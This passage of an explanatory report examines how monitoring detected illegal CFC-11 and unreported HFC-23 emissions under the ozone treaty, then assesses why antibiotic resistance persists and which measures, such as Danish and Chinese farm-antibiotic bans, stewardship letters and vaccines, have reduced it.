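Stations near industry can locate a source of emissions, but remote stations cannot, because the air that reaches them has mixed over long distances. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby et al., 2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind sometimes brings polluted air from the Chinese mainland. It combined the timing and size of these pulses with models of where the air had been. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global increase. The rest could not be located because much of the world had no suitable stations.

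The measurements also couldn't identify individual factories. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11 to make foam. The measurements couldn't show how much CFC-11 the factories had produced either, because most of it was still inside the foam. A later estimate put the extra amount stored in foam at 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes.

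Global emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their 2008–2012 level, and emissions from eastern China also returned to their earlier level. Chinese authorities inspected factories after the discovery, which may have helped end the illegal production. But *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park et al., 2021) found that emissions of two chemicals associated with CFC-11 production had dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11 itself. Some of the illegal production may therefore have stopped before the discovery became public. The episode is strong evidence that monitoring can detect cheating, but it is less clear that detection stopped the cheating in this case.

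### The feedstock exemption

CFC-11 production broke the treaty's rules, but factories legally make larger quantities of ozone-depleting substances. The treaty doesn't restrict chemicals used as *feedstock*, which a factory uses up in making another chemical. Meg Seki, who heads the treaty's UN secretariat, told its members in November 2026 that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. That figure can only refer to restricted uses, because factories made about 1.2 million tonnes of one such substance, HCFC-22, in 2023, much of it as feedstock.

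The exemption seemed harmless in the early 1990s. Technical experts estimated that well-managed plants lost only about 0.5% of what they produced. They also expected feedstock use to shrink, since one of the main feedstocks, carbon tetrachloride, was used to make CFCs, which were soon to be phased out.

Neither expectation held. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. Manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride to make newer refrigerants, which are replacing gases that warm the climate, and they use HCFC-142b to make a plastic for electric car batteries. Typical feedstock losses are now about 3.6%, of which 2.5 percentage points escape during production, 0.5 during distribution and 0.6 during conversion into the final product. Losses of carbon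 tetrachloride are 4.3%. The first sign of these higher losses was that tens of thousands of tonnes of carbon tetrachloride kept reaching the air each year after the 2010 ban on other uses, far more than losses of 0.5% and other known sources could explain.

Reimann and colleagues projected three scenarios to 2100. They measured recovery by the combined amount of chlorine and bromine in the mid-latitude stratosphere, weighted by each element's effect on ozone, and calculated when that amount would return to its 1980 level. Emissions are expressed as the amount of CFC-11 that would do the same damage to ozone, in thousands of tonnes. They start at 90 in 2024.

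| Scenario | Share of feedstock lost | Emissions in 2050 | Return to 1980 level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current losses continue | Mostly 3.6%, or 4.3% for carbon tetrachloride | 63 | 2073 |
| Losses fall to the level assumed in the 1990s | 0.5% | 30 | 2066 |
| No losses | 0% | 15 | 2065 |

Current losses would thus delay recovery by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. Almost all of that delay would disappear if plants achieved the 0.5% that negotiators had been told to expect, so countries could solve most of the problem without banning feedstocks. (The chlorine date of 2066 is unrelated to the 2066 date for Antarctic ozone. Outside the polar regions, ozone can recover before chlorine does, partly because carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere and slows the reactions that destroy ozone.)

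The projection assumes that loss rates stay constant and that demand grows, for some chemicals until as late as 2050, though Reimann and colleagues concede that demand for the newer refrigerants is hard to predict. Uncertainty about losses is largest for halon-1301, where some evidence suggests a loss rate of 26% instead of 3.6%. The higher rate would add another 11,000 tonnes to the 2050 figure. The treaty's members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but could not agree (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

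### The Kigali Amendment and HFC-23

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and don't destroy ozone. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, and the members of the Montreal Protocol adopted an amendment in Kigali in 2016 to cut them in stages. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 members had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and that almost all members have met their first targets. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's estimate that the amendment would avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100. That estimate depends on decades of future compliance, and so far the totals, which governments report themselves, have fallen for one year.

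HFC-23 shows how unreliable such reports can be. Factories that make HCFC-22 produce HFC-23 as a by-product, and over a century a tonne of the by-product warms the climate about 14,600 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The factories can capture and destroy it, and since 2020 the amendment has required the countries that ratified it to do so "to the extent practicable". *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), by the treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), compares what countries reported with what is in the air.

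| HFC-23 in 2024 | Tonnes |
| --- | --- |
| Generated by factories, as reported | 23,809 |
| Emitted by factories, as reported | 1,003 |
| Emitted by all known sources, estimated | 1,500–3,500 |
| Emitted worldwide, calculated from measurements of the air | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

According to reported figures, factories release only about 4% of the HFC-23 they generate. If the reported amount generated is correct and all the HFC-23 entering the air comes from these factories, they release nearly 60%. The unexplained difference of roughly 10,000 tonnes a year has the same warming effect as about 146 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

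Estimates of HFC-23 emissions from observations and from reports had agreed well for twenty years. Around 2010, factories in developing countries, mostly in China, were destroying nearly 10,000 tonnes of the gas a year under a UN scheme that verified the destruction and awarded carbon credits. The European Union, the main buyer of carbon credits, stopped accepting credits for HFC-23 in 2013. A gap between the estimates opened in 2015 and reached about 15,000 tonnes within a few years. Over the same period, a few developing countries reported destroying over 15,000 tonnes more, but observed emissions did not fall. One plausible explanation is that the factories destroyed less than they reported once nobody was paying for verified results. The timing fits, but it doesn't rule out an unknown source that appeared around the same time.

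Researchers have located only part of the missing HFC-23. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, estimated emissions from eastern China at 5,600 tonnes in 2023, while China reported about 900 for the whole country. The difference explains about 40% of the global gap. All the regional estimates added up to just 43% of global emissions. They didn't cover India, Russia, Mexico, Argentina or the United States, which also make HCFC-22, but the countries with at least partial coverage accounted for 93% of the HFC-23 that factories reported generating. Either the unmonitored areas generate far more than their governments report, or much of the gas comes from a source that nobody has identified. TEAP looked for other sources and found none large enough.

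### What the members agreed in November 2026

The treaty's members met again in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. On HFC-23, they encouraged countries to share emissions estimates based on air measurements and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. Sharing is voluntary, so a country whose factories emit more than it reports can decline.

They also discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they agreed the issue was important but adopted no decision because they could not settle matters such as operating arrangements for host countries. The existing network is shrinking. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. Scientists could trace CFC-11 to Shandong and Hebei because two stations happened to be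 downwind. If illegal production began in a region without stations, remote sites might still detect a global increase, but nobody would know which government to ask about it. Members also failed to agree on a proposal to strengthen import and export licensing, data reporting and measures against illegal trade, and will take it up again in 2027.

They did agree on money for developing countries. The Multilateral Fund will have $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new and $335 million is left over from earlier years. Before the deal, allAfrica reported that TEAP had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The full sum is just over half of even the lower estimate, and the new money is less than a third of it. The secretariat calls the support adequate. The large unspent balance suggests that money has not been the only constraint on projects so far.

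## Why is antibiotic resistance so hard to reverse?

Resistant bacteria can stay common for years after doctors stop prescribing a drug because they keep multiplying, whereas the amount of CFCs in the air falls once factories stop emitting them. How fast the bacteria decline depends on how much resistance slows their growth and on whether the use of other drugs still gives them an advantage. Antibiotic use is also hard to reduce because people benefit from it now, while the resistance they cause mostly harms others.

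### Deaths and trends

The most detailed estimates of deaths come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) Project. Its *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (2024) counts deaths in two ways. Deaths *attributable* to resistance would not have happened if the same infections had responded to the usual drugs. Deaths *associated* with resistance would not have happened if the people with resistant infections had had no infection at all. The paper estimates that there were 4.71 million associated deaths in 2021, including 1.14 million attributable deaths. By this estimate, about three-quarters of the 4.71 million people would have died even if the usual drugs had worked.

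Deaths from resistance rose only slightly overall between 1990 and 2019. They fell by more than half among children under five, mostly because of better infection prevention, but rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over. The University of Oxford (2024) attributes the small drop between 2019 and 2021 to social distancing and other disease control measures, so it isn't evidence that resistance was retreating. GRAM's central forecast for 2050 is 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance and 8.22 million associated with it. Attributable deaths from 2025 to 2050 would total more than 39 million, according to CIDRAP's *Study forecasts more than 39 million deaths from antimicrobial resistance by 2050*.

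Death counts also depend on how many people fall ill and how well hospitals treat them, so measuring resistance itself requires laboratory tests. The World Health Organization (WHO) collected results from 104 countries for its *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025). About one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant, ranging from one in eleven in the Western Pacific to almost one in three in South-East Asia and the Eastern Mediterranean. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance increased in 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO tracked, by 5 to 15% a year. The fastest clear increase was in the resistance of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections, to imipenem, a drug for severe cases. At that rate, the resistant share doubles in about five years. But the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* resistant to methicillin (MRSA)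 fell by about 2.5% a year.

The "one in six" figure is less reliable than the trends within well-monitored countries. Countries that test few patients report much more resistance, partly because their samples come from large hospitals that treat the sickest people.

### How resistance arises and spreads

A bacterium can become resistant through a *mutation*, a chance change in its DNA, or by acquiring a gene from another bacterium. Resistance to sulfonamides, antibiotics in use since the 1930s, arises in both ways. These drugs block an enzyme that bacteria need to make folate, a vitamin. *Resistance evolution under potentiated sulphonamide pressure in Escherichia coli* explains that a mutation can alter the enzyme so that the drug no longer blocks it. More commonly, the bacterium acquires a gene called *sul*, which codes for another version of the enzyme that sulfonamides bind poorly.

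Resistance genes often sit on *plasmids*, small pieces of DNA separate from the bacterium's main chromosome. Many plasmids can copy themselves from one bacterium into another, sometimes of a different species. Resistance can therefore spread faster than the bacteria that first carried it, and a harmless gut bacterium can pass it to one that causes disease.

Antibiotics then favour whichever bacteria have these mutations or genes. The drugs act on all the bacteria they reach, including those that weren't making the patient ill. *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026) describes a study in which 60 volunteers took a short course of ciprofloxacin. Resistant gut bacteria took over in many cases, and in most participants they had not declined 70 days later.

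Resistant bacteria and their genes also travel between people, animals and the environment. *Prevalence and characterization of plasmids carrying sulfonamide resistance genes among Escherichia coli* found sulfonamide-resistant *E. coli* in 17% of samples of pig faeces, 18% of pig carcasses and 45% of human stools. The same gene, *sul2*, was the most common in all three. This suggests that a hospital cannot manage resistance alone, though it doesn't show which way the gene travelled. Sewage and farm runoff carry antibiotics into soil and water, where they can also select for resistance, and poor sanitation worsens the problem, as Shetty (2026) reports in *Without Urgent Action, AMR Could Cause 39 Million Deaths By 2050*.

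### How fast resistance declines without the drug

Resistance often has a *fitness cost*, meaning that resistant bacteria reproduce more slowly than sensitive ones when no antibiotic is present. This may happen because an altered enzyme works less well, for example. If people stop using the drug, sensitive bacteria should gradually outcompete resistant ones, and the larger the fitness cost, the faster this should happen.

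The calculation is simplest with odds. If a share *p* of the bacteria is resistant, the odds of resistance are *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose that the natural logarithm of the odds falls by *s* in each generation:

ln(odds after *t* generations) = ln(odds at the start) − *s* × *t*

At a resistant share of 50%, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0. At 5%, the odds are 1/19 and the logarithm is −2.94. A fall from 50% to 5% therefore takes 2.94/*s* generations. The last column of the table uses an illustrative rate of one division a day.

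| Fall in log-odds per generation (*s*) | Generations from 50% to 5% | Time at one generation a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 29 | 1 month |
| 0.01 | 294 | 10 months |
| 0.001 | 2,940 | 8 years |
| 0.0001 | 29,400 | 81 years |

Resistance rises much faster than it falls. In the earlier example of a drug that kills 999 of every 1,000 sensitive bacteria, one treatment multiplies the odds of resistance by 1,000, which adds 6.9 to their natural logarithm. If *s* is 0.01, reversing that increase takes about 690 generations. If resistance has fallen to 5%, one more treatment raises it to 98%. So a drug that works again after a long break from use may soon stop working if doctors return to using it heavily.

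In laboratory measurements, resistance mutations often reduce bacterial fitness enough that resistance should decline quickly without antibiotics. *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* (Melnyk, Wong and Kassen, 2014) combined results for 179 mutations from experiments in which a resistant strain competed, without antibiotics, against an otherwise identical sensitive strain. The resistant strains' average fitness was 0.88, where 1 means equal to the sensitive strain. At that fitness, the resistant share of a population would fall from 50% to 5% within a few dozen generations. But the effect varied widely, and the paper left out resistance carried on plasmids, which tends to reduce fitness less.

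Bacteria can also regain the growth they lost to resistance through a *compensatory mutation*, a second mutation that leaves the resistance intact. In a classic experiment, Schrag and Perrot grew streptomycin-resistant *E. coli* without the drug. Resistance persisted, contrary to their expectation, because the bacteria evolved compensatory mutations. Many later experiments had the same result.

MacLean and Vogwill (2014), in *Limits to compensatory adaptation and the persistence of antibiotic resistance*, argue that these experiments exaggerate the problem. Each starts with a single resistant clone, so the only way back to sensitivity is a mutation that exactly reverses the first. In a population of a million bacteria, that mutation would take about 10,000 generations to appear. In patients, some sensitive bacteria usually survive treatment and can outgrow the resistant ones before compensation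 happens. In one study of children treated with amoxicillin, resistance in *Haemophilus* bacteria returned to its earlier level within 12 weeks. In the United States, resistance rises and falls with the seasons, shortly after prescriptions do, which would be unlikely if most resistant bacteria no longer had a fitness cost. The best evidence of compensation in patients comes from tuberculosis, where months of treatment can eliminate the sensitive bacteria.

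*Co-selection* may be a more common reason that resistance persists. If a plasmid carries genes for resistance to both sulfonamides and ampicillin, every course of ampicillin favours bacteria that also resist sulfonamides. Resistance to sulfonamides could therefore stay high even if doctors stopped prescribing them.

### Finland and Britain

Two countries sharply cut their use of an antibiotic in the 1990s, with opposite results. In Finland, erythromycin use had tripled during the 1980s. Resistance in group A streptococci, which cause throat and skin infections, rose from 5% in 1988 to 13% in 1990 (*Erythromycin Resistance in Group A Strep*). In 1991, national guidelines recommended that doctors prescribe fewer macrolides, the family of drugs that includes erythromycin. Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues then tracked resistance across the country in *The effect of changes in the consumption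 of macrolide antibiotics* (1997).

Sulfonamide prescriptions in Britain almost disappeared after a national restriction. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (Enne, Livermore and colleagues, 2001) compared *E. coli* from patients at the Royal London Hospital before and after the decline.

| | Finland | Britain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use before and after | 2.40 to 1.38 daily doses per 1,000 people (1991–1992) | 320,000 to 7,000 prescriptions a year (1991–1999) |
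| Reduction in use | 43% | 98% |
| Bacterial samples | 39,247 from throat swabs and pus, nationwide | 719 from one hospital |
| Resistance before and after | 16.5% to 8.6% (1992–1996) | 39.7% to 46.0% (1991–1999) |

Neither study had a control group. In Finland, resistance rose with antibiotic use and fell after use did, which fits the theory well, but the strains of streptococci in circulation also change for other reasons. *Decline in macrolide resistance rates among Streptococcus pyogenes causing pharyngitis in children* found that resistance in the same species fell in Italy while macrolide use stayed roughly constant, and cites a study in Slovenia where resistance rose although use had decreased. Part of the Finnish decline may therefore have come from a chance change in strains rather than from lower use.

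The British samples came from a single hospital, so they cannot show what happened nationally. They do rule out a large fall in resistance at that hospital, since the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a decrease of 0.9 percentage points to an increase of 13.3. Resistance there was still high in 2004.

Pennings lists four conditions that probably have to hold for resistance to fall consistently after a cut in antibiotic use. Resistance must have a fitness cost that compensatory mutations have not removed, and use must actually have fallen. Resistant bacteria must not arrive from elsewhere faster than they decline locally, and the resistance gene must not be linked to other genes that still benefit the bacteria.

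The main obstacle in Britain was probably the genetic linkage between sulfonamide resistance and resistance to other drugs. The share of samples with the sulfonamide resistance gene *sul2* rose from 26.7% to 36.5%. Enne and colleagues found the gene on large plasmids, at least some of which carried resistance to several drugs and could copy themselves into other bacteria. Bacteria with sulfonamide resistance also tended to resist the antibiotics that doctors prescribed instead, so using those drugs could keep *sul2* common.

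Sulfonamide resistance also did not measurably reduce the bacteria's fitness in the laboratory. *Antimicrobial Drug Resistance in Escherichia coli from Humans and Food Animals* found it in human samples from as early as 1950, so the bacteria had decades to evolve compensatory mutations, though nobody has shown that they did. Farms were another possible source of resistance, because vets continued to use sulfonamides.

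The type of bacterium may also have mattered. Streptococci are Gram-positive, with a thick cell wall, while *E. coli* is Gram-negative, with a thin one. In Melnyk and colleagues' data, resistant Gram-positive bacteria had an average fitness of 0.82, compared with 0.97 for Gram-negative ones, though the data were uneven. But co-selection can affect streptococci too. *Antimicrobial Drug Use and Macrolide-Resistant Streptococcus pyogenes, Belgium* describes a macrolide-resistant strain that became dominant in 2008 and 2009, and nearly all samples of it also carried a gene for tetracycline resistance. Finland's success is therefore weak evidence that the same would happen with another drug, or even with the same bacterium elsewhere.

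### Who gains and who pays

Fleming's example of Mr X illustrates how one person's use of antibiotics can harm others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's infection is probably viral, so a course of antibiotics has only a 1% chance of helping, and that the course adds a one-in-a-million risk of an untreatable infection for each of a million other people. On average, it causes one untreatable infection in exchange for a 1% chance of helping the patient. Taking the antibiotics is still the better choice for the patient, who bears almost none of the harm.

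Doctors who try to be careful often have no laboratory test to show whether an infection is bacterial or which drug will work, and a patient could die if they guess too cautiously. WHO reports that only 1.3% of clinical laboratories in sub-Saharan Africa are designated to test for bacteria. As a result, many doctors there rely on drugs that kill a wide range of bacteria, including some that WHO wants to reserve for severe cases.

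Antibiotics also cannot be phased out as CFCs were. Many people die because they cannot get or afford an antibiotic that works. GRAM estimates that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. (This exceeds the forecast of 39 million deaths attributable to resistance because it also includes deaths from other causes.) Cutting everyone's use by the same percentage would reduce waste in some places but deny people necessary treatment in others. Governments would have to cut unnecessary use while expanding access, which is much harder to define and check than a ban on a chemical.

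New drugs could make up for the loss of old ones, but companies have little financial reason to develop them. Doctors should keep a new antibiotic for infections that nothing else can treat, which limits sales while the patent runs out. Everyone benefits from having an effective drug in reserve, but a company paid per course earns nothing from people who never need it. If the company promotes the drug widely to recover its costs, it speeds up resistance. WHO describes the supply of antibiotics in development as weak and unlikely to provide effective alternatives soon for several of the most serious threats. GRAM estimates that new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria could prevent 11.1 million deaths by 2050, far fewer than better care and access would.

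## Which measures against antibiotic resistance have worked?

Bans on particular antibiotics in animal feed have the best record. After several of these bans, resistance to the banned drug fell within a few years in animals, and in China it fell in people too. Programmes to change doctors' prescribing have usually reduced antibiotic use by less, and there is little evidence that they reduced resistance. Hospital hygiene and vaccination have prevented many resistant infections directly. But none of these measures has visibly changed the global trend in resistance.

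### Denmark's ban on growth promoters

Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make their animals grow faster. In 1994 these *growth promoters* made up more than half of the antibiotics that Danish farmers gave their animals. One of them, avoparcin, is a close chemical relative of vancomycin, which was then one of the few drugs that still worked against some hospital infections. Researchers found vancomycin-resistant enterococci, a type of gut bacteria, outside British hospitals in 1993 and in Denmark soon afterwards (Hammerum, Heuer and colleagues, 2007, *Danish Integrated Antimicrobial Resistance Monitoring and Research Program*). Farmers had never given their animals vancomycin, so avoparcin was the suspected cause.

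Denmark banned the growth promoter avoparcin in May 1995, but total use of growth promoters kept rising until 1998 because farmers could use others. Denmark banned a second one, virginiamycin, in January 1998, and that spring Danish producers voluntarily stopped using all growth promoters in broiler chickens and older pigs. According to *Restrictions on antimicrobial use in food animal production*, total antibiotic use in Danish animals then fell, and by 2003 it was 35% below its 1996 level. But the amount used to treat sick animals roughly doubled, largely because of newly weaned pigs. The European Union ended the use of growth promoters in 2006.

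In chickens, vancomycin resistance fell to under 3% of *Enterococcus faecium* samples by 2005, though more sensitive tests could still find small numbers of resistant bacteria in many flocks years after the ban.

In pigs, resistance hardly changed at first. Nearly all the resistant bacteria belonged to one strain, which carried the vancomycin-resistance gene on the same piece of DNA as a gene for resistance to macrolides. Farmers were still giving pigs a macrolide called tylosin, which favoured bacteria with both genes. They sharply cut its use in 1998, and vancomycin resistance in pigs fell in 1999 and 2000. The same kind of co-selection probably kept sulfonamide resistance high in Britain, but in Denmark the other drug was also largely withdrawn.

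The benefit to people is less certain. Danish researchers found only three cases of vancomycin-resistant *E. faecium* among 485 healthy volunteers, but they began screening in 2002 and had no earlier figure for comparison. The Dutch evidence is better. *Reduced Antibiotic Use in Livestock* reports that vancomycin-resistant enterococci had declined in both farm animals and healthy people within two years of the avoparcin ban in the Netherlands.

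Some critics argued that the Danish ban made pigs sicker, citing a sixfold rise in gut infections and an increase in piglet deaths from 2.7% to 3.5%. In *Benefits and risks of antimicrobial use in food-producing animals*, Schlundt and Aarestrup (2017) could not find the sixfold figure in the references given for it. They also object that the comparison of piglet deaths covers only the years immediately before and after the ban.

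### Limits on heavy users

After Denmark stopped using growth promoters, most of its remaining farm antibiotic use was for treating pigs, and by 2009 that use was rising. In 2010 the government introduced the "yellow card", which a farm gets if its use exceeds a set limit, originally twice the national average for pigs of the same age. The farm then has nine months to get below the limit. If it fails, a second vet draws up a plan and officials visit every quarter, both at the farmer's expense. The limit for young pigs was originally 28 daily doses per 100 pigs, so about 28 in every 100 could be under treatment on an average day. By 2018 the government had lowered it to 20.2.

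The scheme began to work before the authorities issued the first cards in August 2011. They had sent warning letters to the heaviest users in mid-2010, and Antunes and Jensen (2020), in *Close to a Decade of Decrease in Antimicrobial Usage*, found that by January 2011 use was already falling in 82% of the young-pig herds that had used the most. Use in some of those herds would have fallen back towards the average anyway, because a bad outbreak can make a farm a heavy user for one year. But use also fell in most of the moderate users' herds, and it fell again after the government announced stricter limits in 2014. The *EMA and EFSA Joint Scientific Opinion*, by two European Union agencies, puts the fall in use per pig at 25% between 2009 and 2011.

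Antunes and Jensen did not measure resistance, and other Danish data show no simple link between antibiotic use and resistance from one year to the next. The DTU National Food Institute's *DANMAP 2024 shows low resistance in Danish chicken meat* (2025) reports that antibiotic use in pigs rose by less than 1% in 2024, while the share of *E. coli* from pigs that was sensitive to every tested drug fell by 8 percentage points. Use in cattle rose by 4%, but the sensitive share in young cattle rose by 11 points. The institute could not explain this.

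One reason for the weak link may be that farms exchange bacteria. According to the institute's *Antibiotic Use and Resistance in Danish Pig Production* (2026), farmers move pigs between herds so often that resistant bacteria quickly reach almost every herd. The heaviest-using quarter of herds uses six times as much antibiotic as the lightest-using quarter, so a careful farmer may buy pigs carrying resistant bacteria from other farms. This is a small-scale collective-action problem, and a limit on every farm suits it better than an appeal to individual farmers.

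Danish use has since begun to rise again. The European Union banned medicinal zinc oxide, which farmers had used to prevent diarrhoea in piglets, and antibiotic use in young-pig herds increased by about 5%. *Svineproduktionens løftebrud fortsætter* (2026), by the campaign group Dyrenes Beskyttelse, reports that use in pigs grew in 2025 for the third year in a row, and that Denmark missed its target of an 8% cut by 2023 and postponed it to 2027. According to Bønløkke (2026), in *L&F Sektor for Gris*, the pig industry replied that use had fallen in the first nine months of 2026 and that it might reach the target a year early.

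The Netherlands and Britain made larger cuts. The Dutch government set national targets, and an independent body compared each farm and vet with a benchmark. Antibiotic sales more than halved between 2009 and 2013, and resistance in *E. coli* from pigs and calves declined. In Britain, where the industry's targets were voluntary, sales relative to the animals' weight were 56% lower in 2025 than in 2014, according to EconoTimes' *UK Food-Producing Animal Antibiotic Sales Rise 2%, Still 56% Below 2014* (2026). Over the same period, the share of *E. coli* from pigs, chickens and turkeys that resisted several kinds of antibiotic fell from 57.7% to 29.0%. Neither country had a comparison group, but a halving of resistance over ten years is harder to attribute to chance than a change in a single year.

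These reductions may be reaching their limit. Multidrug resistance in British livestock was 26.6% a year earlier, and antibiotic sales rose 2% in 2025. The European Medicines Agency's *New report provides first EU-level analysis of antimicrobial use by animal species* (2026) also notes a recent increase in sales across the European Union. Routine doses for healthy animals are the easiest to give up, and the remaining doses more often treat sick animals.

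### China's withdrawal of colistin

Doctors now reserve colistin, an old antibiotic, for infections that almost nothing else can treat. Chinese farmers fed it to pigs and poultry to promote growth. In 2015 researchers in China reported a gene called *mcr-1*, which makes bacteria resistant to colistin and can spread between species on plasmids. The government announced in November 2016 that it would withdraw colistin as a feed additive, and the ban took full effect on 30 April 2017. Production of colistin for feed fell by about 90% between 2015 and 2018.

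| Share carrying *mcr-1* or bacteria with such a gene | Before the ban | After the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Samples from pig farms | 81% | 23% |
| Samples of pork | 52% | 29% |
| Soil and water around slaughterhouses | 49% | 27% |
| People tested at hospitals in 24 large cities | 14.3% (2016) | 6.3% (2019) |

The first three rows come from a study summarized in *Antimicrobial resistance interventions in the animal sector*. The last row comes from Wang and colleagues (2020), as reported in *Clinical Impact of Colistin Banning in Food Animal on mcr-1-Positive Enterobacteriaceae*.

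China had no region without the ban for comparison, but the timing of changes in the gene's prevalence is informative. *Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* found that the gene spread rapidly among hospital patients in 2015 and 2016. Its prevalence began to decline when farmers started cutting back on colistin in late 2016, and dropped again within a month of the full ban. By 2019 the gene was still more common than in 2011–2013, perhaps because China had approved colistin for human patients in January 2017. The decline in poultry was also smaller than in pigs. *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector* combined published samples of poultry *E. coli* and found the gene in just under a fifth of those from before the ban and about an eighth of those from after it.

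Sulfonamide resistance in London did not fall after a similarly large cut in the drug's use. That resistance was decades old, whereas the *mcr-1* gene had become common only recently. If that explains the difference, governments have more to gain from withdrawing a drug soon after resistance appears.

### Changing what doctors prescribe

*Stewardship* programmes limit antibiotics to the cases that need them, at the doses needed. They are harder to enforce than a feed ban, because no rule can settle in advance whether a particular patient needs a drug. Hammerum and colleagues report that in Denmark, up to 2006, three legal restrictions on farm antibiotics all had the intended effect. The authorities also published five warnings to doctors about resistance or rising use. One worked, three did not, and the effect of the fifth was unknown. Antibiotic use in Danish hospitals, measured per day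 of patient care, rose by 39% between 1997 and 2004.

The best-tested method is to show doctors how they compare with others. In an English trial by Hallsworth and colleagues (2016), the Chief Medical Officer wrote to general practices with high prescribing rates to say that most practices in their area prescribed less. The letter also suggested three ways to prescribe less, such as giving patients a prescription to use only if they did not improve. The researchers randomly chose which of about 1,500 practices received the letter. *Moving the mean with feedback* reports that over the next six months those practices prescribed 127 antibiotics per 1,000 people, compared with 131 in the others. *Antibiotic overuse as a modifiable early-life risk factor for non-communicable diseases* gives the effect as a 3.3% reduction (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.8%).

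Random assignment makes this trial stronger evidence of cause than anything from the farms, and a letter costs almost nothing. But the trial did not measure resistance. A 98% cut in sulfonamide use did not detectably change resistance, so a 3% cut in some practices is very unlikely to have done so.

Better diagnosis can have a much larger effect where doctors have little information to guide them. In Tanzania, health workers used a smartphone tool that guided them step by step through assessing a sick child. They prescribed antibiotics at the first visit to 15.4% of children, compared with 84.3% under standard practice. England has less to gain, since about 20% of its primary-care antibiotic prescriptions are inappropriate, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), a report by British members of parliament.

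Sweden has the longest-running national programme. *Lessons learnt during 20 years of the Swedish strategic programme* explains that Sweden set up the programme, Strama, in 1995 because of a rapid spread of resistant pneumococci, which cause pneumonia and ear infections. Local Strama groups work directly with prescribers and give them data on their own prescribing. The long-term national target is no more than 250 prescriptions per 1,000 inhabitants a year. Outpatient prescriptions for children fell from 266 to 194 per 1,000 between 2006 and 2014.

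It is unclear how much of this Strama caused. *Factors influencing antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections in primary care* notes that prescribing fell by a similar amount in Norway, Finland, Denmark and England over the same period. It also lists other possible causes, including payments for meeting prescribing targets and the vaccination of children against pneumococci from 2009. *Interventions for prudent antibiotic use in primary healthcare* tested two Strama methods with data from western Sweden. An educational visit reduced prescribing only in public health centres and only temporarily, and a meeting at which staff reviewed their own prescribing had no detectable effect. The programme as a whole may still work, because years of repeated contact could have more effect than a single visit.

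Resistance in Sweden is low by international standards, but the Public Accounts Committee attributes low resistance in some Nordic countries partly to good general health and high vaccination rates. *E. coli* that resist cephalosporins, a major family of antibiotics, became more common in Sweden while prescribing fell.

### Preventing infections

Preventing infections reduces both the need for antibiotics and the number of deaths from resistant bacteria. In 2004 the British government told English hospitals to halve their MRSA bloodstream infections by 2008. Hospitals already had to report each case, and the government published the figures for each hospital. Staff improved hand-washing and the care of drips and catheters, and began to test patients for MRSA on admission. Reported infections fell from about 7,700 in 2003–04 to about 2,900 in 2008–09, and continued to fall.

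Part of this decline may have come from changes in the bacteria. In Oxfordshire, the decline was concentrated in one strain and began before hospitals stepped up infection control. But the national decline was steep and lasted for years after the target, and controlling the spread of bacteria between patients in a hospital should reduce infections whichever strain is common.

England then tried to repeat this success with bloodstream infections caused by Gram-negative bacteria such as *E. coli*. Its plan for 2019–2024 included a target of halving them, which the government missed. The current target is only to stop the number from rising. MRSA spread largely inside hospitals, where managers could change how staff worked. There is no equivalent place to control *E. coli*, because it lives in everyone's gut and many of these infections begin at home, for example as a urinary infection in an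 elderly person.

Vaccines also reduce resistance, though bacteria can partly evade them. In 2000 the United States began vaccinating children against seven of the more than 90 types of pneumococcus, including the types responsible for most penicillin-resistant disease. By 2004, serious penicillin-resistant infections had fallen by more than half. They also declined among adults, who had not had the vaccine but caught fewer infections from children.

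The vaccine left room for types it did not cover to spread. One of these, 19A, was often resistant to antibiotics, and the rate of serious 19A disease in children under two roughly quadrupled. This *serotype replacement* is a form of evolution against the remedy, and an exception to Kennedy and Read's finding that vaccines rarely fail in this way. However, the vaccine prevented many more infections than the increase added. In 2010 a new vaccine added 19A and five other types, after which 19A disease declined too.

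### Paying for new drugs by subscription

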